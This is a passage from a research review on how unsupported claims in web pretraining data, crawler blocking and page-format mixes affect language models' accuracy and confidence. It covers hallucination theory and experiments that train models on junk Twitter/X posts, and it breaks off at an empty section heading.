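Longpre and colleagues found that this kind of blocking spread quickly. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from domains that fully barred at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest domains, the blocked share of news-site tokens rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The researchers suggest that crawls that respect these rules may collect less from news sites and forums and more from online shops and organisations' websites. This would plausibly increase unsupported text, since shops publish a lot of product copy.

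Blocking one crawler does not block the others. In April 2024, domains that blocked OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, while domains that blocked Common Crawl's held 13.3%. If a newspaper blocks OpenAI's crawlers but not Common Crawl's, its pages will still appear in Common Crawl's public archive, where OpenAI or anyone else can download them.

Reputable news sites are much more likely than misinformation sites to bar AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sources for factual accuracy. The study checked each site's robots.txt file for rules on 63 AI crawlers. Of the sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared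 with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In archived copies of the files, the reputable share rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the misinformation share stayed below 10%.

These percentages leave out sites without a robots.txt file, which are much more common among the misinformation sites. With every working site included, the shares are 57.8% for reputable sites and 6.7% for misinformation sites, so the gap hardly changes. The gap is smaller for any single crawler. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites.

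Misinformation sites make up 17% of the working sites on the two lists. If a crawler obeys robots.txt and is blocked by 45% of the reputable sites that have the file and 5% of the misinformation sites that have it, misinformation sites make up roughly 26% of the sites it may still visit. The 26% does not describe any real corpus, because the calculation counts sites rather than tokens and the lists are not a random sample of the web.

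Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured the contents of robots.txt files, but they make clear that the effect on training data is an inference. It could be wrong because older crawls keep pages from sites that have since blocked crawlers, and because a developer's filters may remove misinformation sites anyway. Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt, which *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes as purely advisory. The paper cites evidence from the internet company Cloudflare that Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared one.

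Misinformation is not always unsupported, but it overlaps with unsupported text more than usual in this study, since Media Bias/Fact Check describes many of its low-rated sites as lacking credible sourcing. If the share of these sites increased, there would probably be more text without evidence as well as more false text.

Few sites outside the news business opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures undercount opt-outs because Lawenda took the lists of addresses from Common Crawl, which excludes sites that block its crawler. A random sample from the Slovak domain registry showed that the Slovak list missed about a third of the opt-outs, but only 4.3% of the reachable sites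 in that sample opted out.

Default settings of platforms and hosting companies, rather than decisions by site owners, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones. Two of the three companies whose defaults Lawenda identified run platforms for online shops, so in some countries opt-outs may remove product copy as well as journalism. But 81% of the Czech opt-outs consisted mainly of a line saying that nobody should train AI on the content. This line doesn't bar crawlers, so the page can still be collected, and developers have to decide whether to respect the opt-out.

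A new default could have a larger effect. According to Chowdhury, Cloudflare, whose network carries more than a fifth of the web, planned from 15 September 2026 to block training crawlers from pages with advertising. The block would apply to newly added domains unless the owner chose otherwise. Advertising funds both reported journalism and articles like "9 Proven Benefits of Walking After Dinner", so the default would block crawlers from both. Whether the remaining text would contain more or less evidence depends on how much of each the crawlers lose.

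### Paid access

A developer that pays a publisher for a license may receive complete articles from a site that blocks other crawlers, and those articles would not appear in any count based on Common Crawl. Public corpora could therefore lose well-sourced news even as some commercial developers get more of it.

Only the companies that hold the licences have this advantage. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026) argue in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* that powerful technology firms are locking up data through exclusive agreements. Both work for organisations that campaign for an open internet, and their article is an opinion piece. Still, if these agreements cover much of the best reporting, the open models that researchers can study may train on a different mix of text from the commercial models that most people use. Findings about how web text affects open models would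 then apply less well to commercial ones.

Pay-per-page systems are still changing. Chowdhury describes a Cloudflare service, in private testing since July 2025, that lets a site charge a crawler for each page. A year later, Cloudflare began reworking it to pay publishers when their content appears in an AI answer. This pays publishers for what a model looks up and gives them little reason to open their full articles to training crawlers.

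### Research papers and their abstracts

Like a paywall teaser, a research abstract is usually free to read on the journal's website, while the methods and data may be in a paper that only subscribers can open. Journals often keep the paper in a separate file, and if the server refuses to send that file, a crawler can't get it by ignoring scripts.

An abstract normally contains more evidence than a teaser. An abstract of the trial of evening walks might mention the 48 participants and the 8% difference in blood sugar. It might leave out how the researchers measured blood sugar, how much the results varied from person to person, and that all the participants had diabetes. The abstract gives a model trained on it a conclusion and a number, but little information about how widely the conclusion applies.

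Many papers are free to read, on the journal's site or in a public repository. The same study can therefore enter a corpus twice, as an abstract from the journal and as a full manuscript from a university's server. Deduplication wouldn't merge the two, because the abstract lacks most of the manuscript's text.

Limits on file size may make crawls more likely to contain abstracts than full papers. According to an erratum published with Skrenta's reply, Common Crawl truncated files larger than one mebibyte, about a million bytes, until March 2025, when it raised the limit to five. An abstract page rarely comes near the old limit, but a PDF with figures easily exceeds it. A PDF also keeps the index of its contents at the end, so software may fail to open a truncated one. Older crawls could therefore contain the abstract of a freely available paper but no usable copy of the paper.

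The available totals for academic text do not separate abstracts from full papers. Longpre and colleagues estimated that academic websites supply 2.6% to 3.1% of the tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. That is close to the 2.7% that Wettig and colleagues found for academic writing, although university websites also contain course pages and press releases.

Even if most papers appeared only as abstracts, the abstracts would make up a small share of the training tokens. If an abstract has 250 words, a full paper has 6,000, and nine studies in ten appear only as abstracts, then abstracts account for about 27% of the academic text, or 0.8% of a corpus that is 3% academic. The corpus would still lack the methods of 90% of the studies.

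This difference in length also complicates comparisons between a model trained on abstracts and one trained on full papers. If both are trained on the same studies, the second gets 24 times as much text, and any advantage it has could come from the extra training. If both are trained on the same amount of text, the first gets 24 times as many findings. The second design could make abstracts look better on a test of scientific facts even if they taught the model nothing about how strong the evidence was.

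## Theory: what next-word prediction learns from unsupported claims

Pretraining uses a page in the corpus only to raise the probability that the model assigns to the page's words. It does not check whether a claim is true or whether the page gives evidence for it. Researchers can therefore use theory to work out what an ideal learner would take from unsupported text. The answer differs between a model's wording and its token probabilities.

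### The training objective

The usual pretraining loss is cross-entropy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of text from which the corpus comes, $\hat p$ is the model's distribution, and $x$ is a document. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to text that people actually wrote. A document's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so predicting one token at a time amounts to the same objective. A standard identity shows where the loss is lowest:

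$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat p)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the text. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The best possible predictor therefore reproduces the distribution of the text, including its false claims.

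Suppose 100 pages discuss a supplement. On 80 of them the key sentence is "It works", on 15 it is "It may work", and on 5 it is "It does not work". If nothing earlier on the page helps predict which sentence appears, the ideal predictor gives the three sentences probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The table compares the ideal predictor's average loss, calculated with natural logarithms, with that of two other predictors.

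| Predictor | "Works" | "May work" | "Does not work" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the pages | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| More certain than the pages | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Sides with the minority | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.85 |

If the supplement is useless, the predictor in the last row is closest to the truth, even though it has by far the highest loss. The loss also penalises the predictor in the middle row because its probabilities are more extreme than the proportions in the pages. Cross-entropy training pushes a model towards the proportions in the text, so it doesn't in itself push the model towards overconfidence.

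The 0.80 is a share of pages, not an estimate of the chance that the supplement works. A model that samples from these probabilities will write "It may work" about 15% of the time because that is how often the pages say it, whatever the evidence. If the software instead always picks the most likely sentence, the model will write "It works" every time. The model's output can therefore be more assertive than the corpus even when its probabilities match the corpus exactly.

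### Facts that appear only once

A model that matched the distribution of text exactly would never make a statement that nobody would write. Real models learn from a sample, and Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model trained on a sample has to make some false statements. Their result is about arbitrary facts, which a learner can't work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It does not apply to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from a rule. The simplest version rests on these assumptions:

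- Each document states at most one arbitrary fact, and the documents are independent draws from a distribution that does not change.
- Every fact in the training data is true.
- Among plausible statements of the same kind, false ones greatly outnumber true ones.
- Every statement that is missing from the training data is equally likely to be true.

Kalai and Vempala also consider only text that the model generates without a prompt. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of false statements $g(H)$ then satisfies

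$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$. Mis is the model's miscalibration, and $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements.

The reasoning starts from the Good–Turing estimate in statistics. If a fifth of the documents in a sample state a fact found nowhere else in it, then about a fifth of new documents will state facts missing from the sample. A calibrated model trained on the sample must therefore assign about a fifth of its probability to statements missing from it. Nearly all such statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

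Suppose 200,000 facts appear only once in a million documents, so $\widehat{MF}$ is 0.20. Suppose also that false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one and that $\delta$ is 1%. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.0062, and a perfectly calibrated model makes false statements at least 19% of the time. If its miscalibration is 0.05, the minimum falls to 14%.

Calibration here applies to whole statements rather than tokens. Kalai and Vempala give the example of old models that predicted each word from the previous two. They were well calibrated word by word but mostly produced gibberish.

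The bound depends on how many times a fact appears, not on whether a page gives evidence for it. It also assumes perfectly accurate training data, so the kind of error it explains would remain even if developers removed every unsupported page from the corpus. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this framework has no separate notion of truth, since a "fact" is anything the source of the training text would state. If a thousand search-optimised pages repeat a false health claim, the claim counts as a fact.

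Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. A published article usually appears in many places, such as other papers' reference lists, its authors' websites and several indexes, so few references are facts that a model sees only once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause fabricated references instead.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple models on facts about films and controlled how often the facts appeared in the training data. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, false statements rose from about 0% to about 50% of the output. Miscalibration also rose, which helps explain why the error rate stayed well below the share of facts that appeared only once.

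They then fine-tuned transformers, the type of network used in current language models, on made-up biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40% in one small model, T5-Small, but worsened its calibration. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to most chatbots, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how repetition would affect a chatbot.

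Developers cannot avoid the problem just by giving up calibration. Das and Srivastava show that, under similar assumptions, any model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will very likely produce some false ones. They also show that more data alone doesn't prevent this.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fits birthdays much better than health claims. A model that has read about walks after dinner has some basis for guessing what walks after lunch do. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data makes plausible but does not settle. If the frontier statements a model generates have an average probability $\gamma$ of being true, it produces $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ true ones for each false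 one, or four at $\gamma = 0.8$. The original bound may therefore considerably overstate the errors for health claims.

### When valid and invalid claims look alike

The inequality in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is more general. It links the errors a model generates to a classification problem that Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Half the test items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random from the set of plausible errors. Let $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ be the numbers of possible valid statements and errors. The researchers turn the language model into a classifier by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If this classifier is wrong at a rate $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, then the model's rate of generating errors satisfies

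$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

In this formula, $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their actual frequency in the training distribution.

The factor of two arises because the classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each counts for half of the classification test but adds its full amount to the generation error. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so accepting a tenth of all errors means generating errors at least a tenth of the time. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the model gives them too little probability. Calibration requires the model's total probability below the threshold to match the training data's, and when errors greatly outnumber valid statements,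 most of that probability goes to errors.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers: the right date and "I don't know". If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.01, the model's error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.01, or about 18%.

Cross-entropy training tends to keep $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss when one scales all probabilities above the threshold together. If the slope is not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not finished. This fits measurements in which base models are fairly well calibrated.

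The paper does not discuss whether pages give evidence, but the inequality suggests one way evidence could matter. The list of nine benefits contains the bare sentence "It lowers your blood sugar." A model can memorise that sentence, but doing so does little to help it judge a claim it has not seen, such as one about cycling and blood sugar. A page explaining that working muscles take up sugar from the blood would help it judge claims about both walking and cycling. If a corpus contained only bare conclusions, more health claims would be arbitrary facts, the classifier would do worse on unseen ones, and the minimum error rate would rise. However, the explanation needs to appear only somewhere in the corpus, so even a large amount of unsupported text does little harm in this way if enough other pages explain the subject.

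The inequality gives no useful lower bound on the error rate for yes-or-no questions. "Does the supplement work?" has one valid answer and one error, so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is 1. Even if the classifier does no better than a coin flip, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1 − $\delta$, which is zero or less.

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training data here too. They mention under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out" that models also copy errors from their training data, but they don't analyze this formally because they consider the connection obvious.

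"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also offers an explanation of overconfidence based on how models are tested, independent of web text. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who optimise models for these scores therefore reward guessing.

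### Assertions whose evidence is out of sight

A different line of theory is more relevant to unsupported text, although it is about models that imitate an expert's actions, not about web pages. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model is trained on records of many rounds, which leave out what the expert knew. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always wins.

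Both lessons are correct as predictions. But if the model plays the game itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize will be inside, although the correct probability is one half. It does this because in its training data, whoever opened a box knew what was in it. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

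When a writer states a conclusion without evidence, readers can't see what the writer knew. Suppose doctors write "It works" after a strong trial and "It may work" after a weak one, and their pages don't mention the trials. "It works" on a doctor's page is then evidence of a strong trial, and a model is right to predict the text that follows accordingly. If the model generates "It works" itself, the sentence is no longer evidence of any trial. But the text so far looks just like the doctor's page, so the model may continue as assertively as if the trial existed, and may even fabricate a description of it.

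In the game, the delusion disappears if the model can see where the prize is before it chooses. The equivalent for web text is a page that gives its evidence before its conclusion, so that the model learns to assert only what the preceding evidence justifies. But many well-supported pages put the conclusion first. A model reading a news article from left to right, for example, has to predict the headline before it reaches the trial that supports it. Evidence added to a page may therefore help less if it comes after the conclusion.

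Later training can also correct the problem. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) shows that a model loses this delusion when it trains further in the situation it will face, with only the information it will have there. Post-training could do this if it rewards a model for asserting only what it has grounds for.

### Scattered errors and types of writer

Token probabilities depend on how much pages agree rather than on how confidently they are worded. Suppose 100 pages confidently state the maximum safe dose of a supplement. Thirty give the right figure, and the other 70 make independent mistakes, with 35 different wrong figures appearing twice each. An ideal predictor gives the right figure a probability of 0.30 and each wrong figure 0.02. The right figure therefore gets 15 times the probability of any other, although most of the pages are wrong. A probability of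 0.30 also reflects considerable doubt, even though no page expressed any.

A model may also distinguish between types of writer. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, and that a model can use these features to infer what kind of writer produced a text. It would then continue the text with the same level of care. On this view, a model could learn how "9 Proven Benefits" pages sound without those pages affecting how it continues a medical reference work.

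Joshi and colleagues tested the idea with Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. After they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions, it answered 74% of unrelated questions in the set truthfully, up from 39%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the rate to 10%. Since the training questions held no information about the test questions, the model must have learned something more general than individual facts.

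The researchers acknowledge that this could still be something superficial. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and the right answer is often "no". On a separate set of common misconceptions, training on true answers raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues also trained small transformers on sums by several artificial writers, who used either the correct or an incorrect meaning of each arithmetic symbol. When some writers were reliable across all symbols, the model gave correct answers for a reliable writer even on a symbol that writer had not used in the training data. When each writer was reliable on different symbols, no clear pattern appeared, and the model gave false answers even for the most reliable writer. Each sum in the experiment had a label identifying its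 writer, whereas a model trained on web pages has to infer the type of writer from the text.

What a model learns from unsupported text therefore depends on whether the text's visible style is correlated with its reliability. Crude keyword stuffing is easy to recognise, but a newspaper's teaser and full article share a house style, so style doesn't indicate that the teaser lacks evidence.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show why a next-word predictor might track truth even without help from style. If false statements tend to appear together, noticing one makes the next easier to predict. In their artificial data, each example contains two statements that are either both correct or both random, and a share $\rho$ of the examples is correct. With very many possible answers, knowing which kind of example it is reading saves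 the model

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits of loss on the second statement. The saving is one bit when half the examples are correct but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small transformers did learn the distinction at 99%, long after they had memorised the individual facts. In a real model, Llama 3 8B, the probability of a correct answer was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

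The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles with labels for whether each event happened, and found that two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events that the article presents as not having happened, so a true sentence such as "The company did not recall the product" contains a "certain-false" event. The result therefore shows only that denials cluster in articles.

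### One error copied across many pages

In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data, "true" means the answer that usually accompanies a subject in training. That definition works only while the majority is right. Suppose the 70 mistaken pages about the supplement's dose had copied one wrong figure from each other, as search-optimised pages often do, instead of making independent mistakes. The ideal predictor now ranks the wrong figure first, with a probability of 0.70 against 0.30 for the right one, even though the number of wrong pages and their confident wording are the same as before.

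Training might still favour truth for some other reason, for example because correct answers follow simpler rules. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with mathematical problems that each appeared with one correct and one incorrect solution. For each problem, Krestnikov divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every error the generator could produce. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

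When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the truth, while smaller models showed none. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the score was 48.8%, or 49.3% for solutions of equal length. Models of up to about three billion parameters gave similar results, with 54–57% for random errors and 49–51% for the consistent rule. Training therefore gave the correct answer no advantage over these consistent errors. However, one experiment with a different kind of false rule showed a small preference for the truth, at 55.6%.

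When the consistent error was more common than the correct solution, the model usually preferred the error. It preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. These results are the closest match to a copied web error, but they come from small models and artificial mathematics, which lacks the styles and reputations of web pages.

On the real web, a page's style could indicate the type of writer and so help a model predict the right answer even when most pages are wrong. Suppose 25 of the 30 pages that give the correct dose are written like a medical reference, but only 5 of the 70 pages that copy the error are, and the rest of both groups are listicles. After an opening in the reference style, the ideal predictor gives the correct dose a probability of 25/30, or 0.83. After a listicle opening, the probability is 5/70, or 0.07.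 This benefit disappears if the pages that copy the error imitate the reference style well.

Deduplication could also help. If it reduced the 70 copies to 20, the right figure would have a probability of 30/50, or 0.60, and would again be the most likely prediction. But software that looks for repeated passages may miss pages that reword the same claim, and anyone who wants a page to look original can easily reword it.

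Models show a similar weakness when they answer a question using several sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that models prefer some types of source to others, but that repeating a claim from less credible sources can reverse the preference. They tested text in the prompt rather than in training, so their results support the analogy but don't show that pretraining works the same way.

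### Predictions for the three senses of confidence

The theory most clearly predicts that a model's wording should be as assertive as the corpus is for a given topic and type of writer. If someone changed "It works" to "It may work" on 40 of the 80 positive pages about the supplement, the ideal predictor's probability of the hedged sentence would rise from 0.15 to 0.55, whether or not the supplement worked.

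The same edit should barely change the token probability of "yes" on a yes-or-no question if the model treats both sentences as leaning towards "yes". Adding copies of one answer to the training text should raise that answer's probability, even if the copies are cautiously worded. A base model could therefore be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident on questions where most pages repeat the same mistake. If such questions are rare, a single calibration score would not reveal the problem.

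The theory predicts much less about stated confidence, because claims on web pages rarely come with a numerical probability. The box game does suggest one test. If a model treats its own assertion as evidence, it should state higher confidence in an answer it has written than in the same answer presented as a stranger's guess.

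## Training experiments with junk text and with added reasoning

Researchers can test how a kind of text affects a model by changing the training text and comparing the results. Some have trained models on junk posts or changed the proportions of different web pages, while others have added the reasoning that pages leave out. Nearly all measured how many test questions the model got right. These experiments can show whether weakly supported text harms a model's abilities, but they provide little evidence about its confidence or citation of sources.

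### Junk posts from Twitter/X

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining four post-trained models on posts from Twitter/X. The revised version of the paper limits its claims to that platform. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. Each training set contained about 1.2 million tokens, and every model went through its set three times. Continued pretraining weakens a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers trained each model on 5,000 instructions with answers before testing it.

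The experiments used two definitions of junk. Under the popularity definition, a junk post is shorter than 30 tokens and has more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The control posts are longer than 100 tokens and have none. Under the clickbait definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by their content. Junk included exaggerated claims, clickbait language, spam and superficial lifestyle posts, while control posts were, for example, accurate, well sourced or clearly reasoned. The sorting instructions also list "unsupported assertions" as junk, so this definition is closer to unsupported text than the popularity definition is. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched those of three human annotators on 76% of the posts they checked.

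The researchers mixed junk and control tweets in different proportions and tested the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly when asked to write out its reasoning first. Without training on tweets, it scored 77.2%.

| Junk in the training set | Popularity definition | Clickbait definition |
|---|---|---|
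| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 |

Under the clickbait definition, the score hardly changes until all the data is junk. With 1,172 test questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the four results from 0% to 80% junk are indistinguishable. About 240,000 tokens of better posts were enough to prevent any measurable loss. The six web formats most likely to contain unsupported text make up only 22.8% of an unfiltered corpus. If the clickbait result also holds for web pages, unsupported text at its actual share of the corpus would not noticeably harm this kind of reasoning.

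When junk was defined by popularity, the score declined more gradually, but most of the drop also came at high junk shares. The score fell 2.8 points as the junk share rose from 0% to 50%, and another 12.1 points as it rose from 50% to 100%.

Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models. On the same test, going from no junk to all junk under the popularity definition lowered its score by 14.9 points and the other three models' scores by 3.9 to 6.7 points. Under the clickbait definition, the other three models' scores fell by 0.3 to 2.6 points.

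### How much of the damage comes from junk

Continued training on almost anything can make a finished model worse. To check for this, Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on the same amount of text from C4, a cleaned web corpus. The model's ARC-Challenge score fell to 66.6%, more than ten points below the original model's. Training on randomly chosen tweets gave 66.8%.

Training on the popularity junk lowered the score by 20 points from the original model's, but training on ordinary web text lowered it by more than half as much. Training on the clickbait junk gave a score of 67.7%, no worse than training on ordinary web text. This test therefore shows no sign that clickbait posts damage reasoning more than typical web pages do.

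Training on clickbait posts led to a somewhat lower score than training on C4 (86.2 compared with 90.3) on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts. On AdvBench, which measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests, training on clickbait gave a risk score of 84.4, compared with 61.4 for the original model. But training on the control posts for the clickbait definition gave 83.8, so nearly all of the increase came from something other than clickbait.

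The damage also depends on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. At ten times the usual rate, training on even the long, unpopular control posts reduced the model's ARC-Challenge score from 47.5% to 37.0% when it answered without written reasoning. At a tenth of the usual rate, training on popularity junk left the score at 46.3%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a small share of tweets would do in a pretraining run of trillions of tokens.

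Text length also complicates the results, because the popularity definition selects posts that are both popular and short. Xing and colleagues tested the two properties separately. On ARC-Challenge with written reasoning, models trained on junk selected only for shortness scored 10.0 points below their control, and models trained on junk selected only for popularity scored 16.6 points below theirs. On RULER, the gap was larger for shortness (16.9 points) than for popularity (13.7). Shortness therefore explains some of the effect, but not all of it.

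Datasets with the same number of tokens can also differ greatly in their number of posts. A set of 1.22 million tokens contains more than 40,000 posts if each is under 30 tokens, but fewer than 12,200 if each is over 100. The short posts therefore give a model many more examples of texts that end after a sentence or two. The clickbait labels are also related to length, since posts that GPT-4o-mini rated as high quality tended to be longer.

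A post's popularity does not measure how much evidence it gives. The popular short posts also had more negative sentiment, anger and insults than the control posts, and any of these could affect a model. Neither definition of junk isolates the effect of missing evidence. That would require comparing posts that make the same claims in the same style, with and without support.

No other group seems to have published a replication. The revised paper includes a larger model, Llama 3 70B, whose ARC-Challenge score without written reasoning fell from 57.8% to 52.7% after training on popularity junk. But there was no control model of that size, so part of the drop could come from continued training on any text.

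### Skipped reasoning and partial recovery

Xing and colleagues found that the junk-trained model often failed because it left out reasoning, a failure they call *thought-skipping*. The model might answer with no reasoning at all, reason without a plan, or list several steps and complete only some of them. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the wrong answers by type of failure.

The clearest comparison is between Llama trained on posts selected only for shortness and Llama trained on posts that were both short and popular. The short-post model got 402 questions wrong and gave no reasoning in 29.8% of those answers (about 120). The short-and-popular model got 501 wrong and gave no reasoning in 74.8% (about 375). It had fewer wrong answers with factual errors, about 59 compared with about 134, partly because an answer without reasoning contains fewer statements that could be false.

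The junk seems to have changed how the model answered more than what it knew. When the test did not ask for written reasoning, the model trained on popularity junk scored only 4.6 points below its control. The pattern also fits the theoretical prediction that a model's style follows its training text, so a model trained on short posts that state a view without supporting it is more likely to answer without explaining its reasoning.

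A model that answers without reasoning is not necessarily confident in its answer. Xing and colleagues measured reasoning, use of long texts, safety and personality traits, but not confidence or calibration. ARC-Challenge is multiple choice, so anyone with the trained models could calculate their calibration error from token probabilities. This would take little extra work and would directly test part of the suspicion about overconfidence.

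The researchers also tried to repair the model. When they asked it to criticise and revise its own reasoning, it made more mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism instead, thought-skipping fell to about its original level after six rounds. GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical errors, so this doesn't prove that the junk-trained model still had its original ability.

Further training only partly repaired the models. Increasing the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000 worked better than adding clean web text, but the best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original on ARC-Challenge with written reasoning and 9 points below on RULER. Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is persistent, but some of the lasting damage may come from continued training rather than from junk, since the model trained on C4 was also 10.6 points below the original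 on ARC-Challenge before any repair.

### Changing the mix of page formats

Wettig and colleagues ran an experiment on web pages that is closer to how developers build a corpus. They used their format labels to vary how much of each format a model trained on. They first trained 512 very small models, each on a different random mix of formats, and measured their loss on the correct answers to two benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the loss from the mix and searched for the mix with the lowest predicted loss. They did the same for topics.

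They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens each. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 51.6% with the original proportions, 53.4% with the new mix of formats, and 54.6% with new mixes of both formats and topics. For models trained on a corpus filtered with FineWeb-Edu, the combined mix raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 56.2%.

The table shows the most relevant changes in the format mix, as percentages of all tokens.

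| Page format | Original corpus | Chosen mix |
|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Organisational news | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Listicles | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Organisational "about" pages | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Truncated pages | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 20.3 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.9 |

The six formats most likely to contain unsupported text fell from 22.8% to 12.6% of the tokens in the mix, while tutorials and academic writing rose from 6.3% to 37.2%. Either change could have produced the gain in accuracy.

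The chosen mix removed spam entirely but nearly doubled the share of listicles, pages like "9 Proven Benefits of Walking After Dinner". This is weak evidence that models benefit from listicles, because their share rose only when the researchers optimised the mix for MMLU and HellaSwag together. It fell to 2.0% when they optimised for MMLU alone and to 2.5% for HellaSwag alone. Wettig and colleagues warn that their predicted mixes are sensitive to noise, which may explain the increase.

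This experiment measures benchmark accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether a page gives evidence. For instance, the chosen mix cuts news articles by about two-thirds, even though reported journalism often names its sources. Having read those articles does not help a model answer questions about everyday situations, and none of the nine benchmarks gives credit for using "may" when a claim is uncertain.

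### Adding the reasoning a page leaves out

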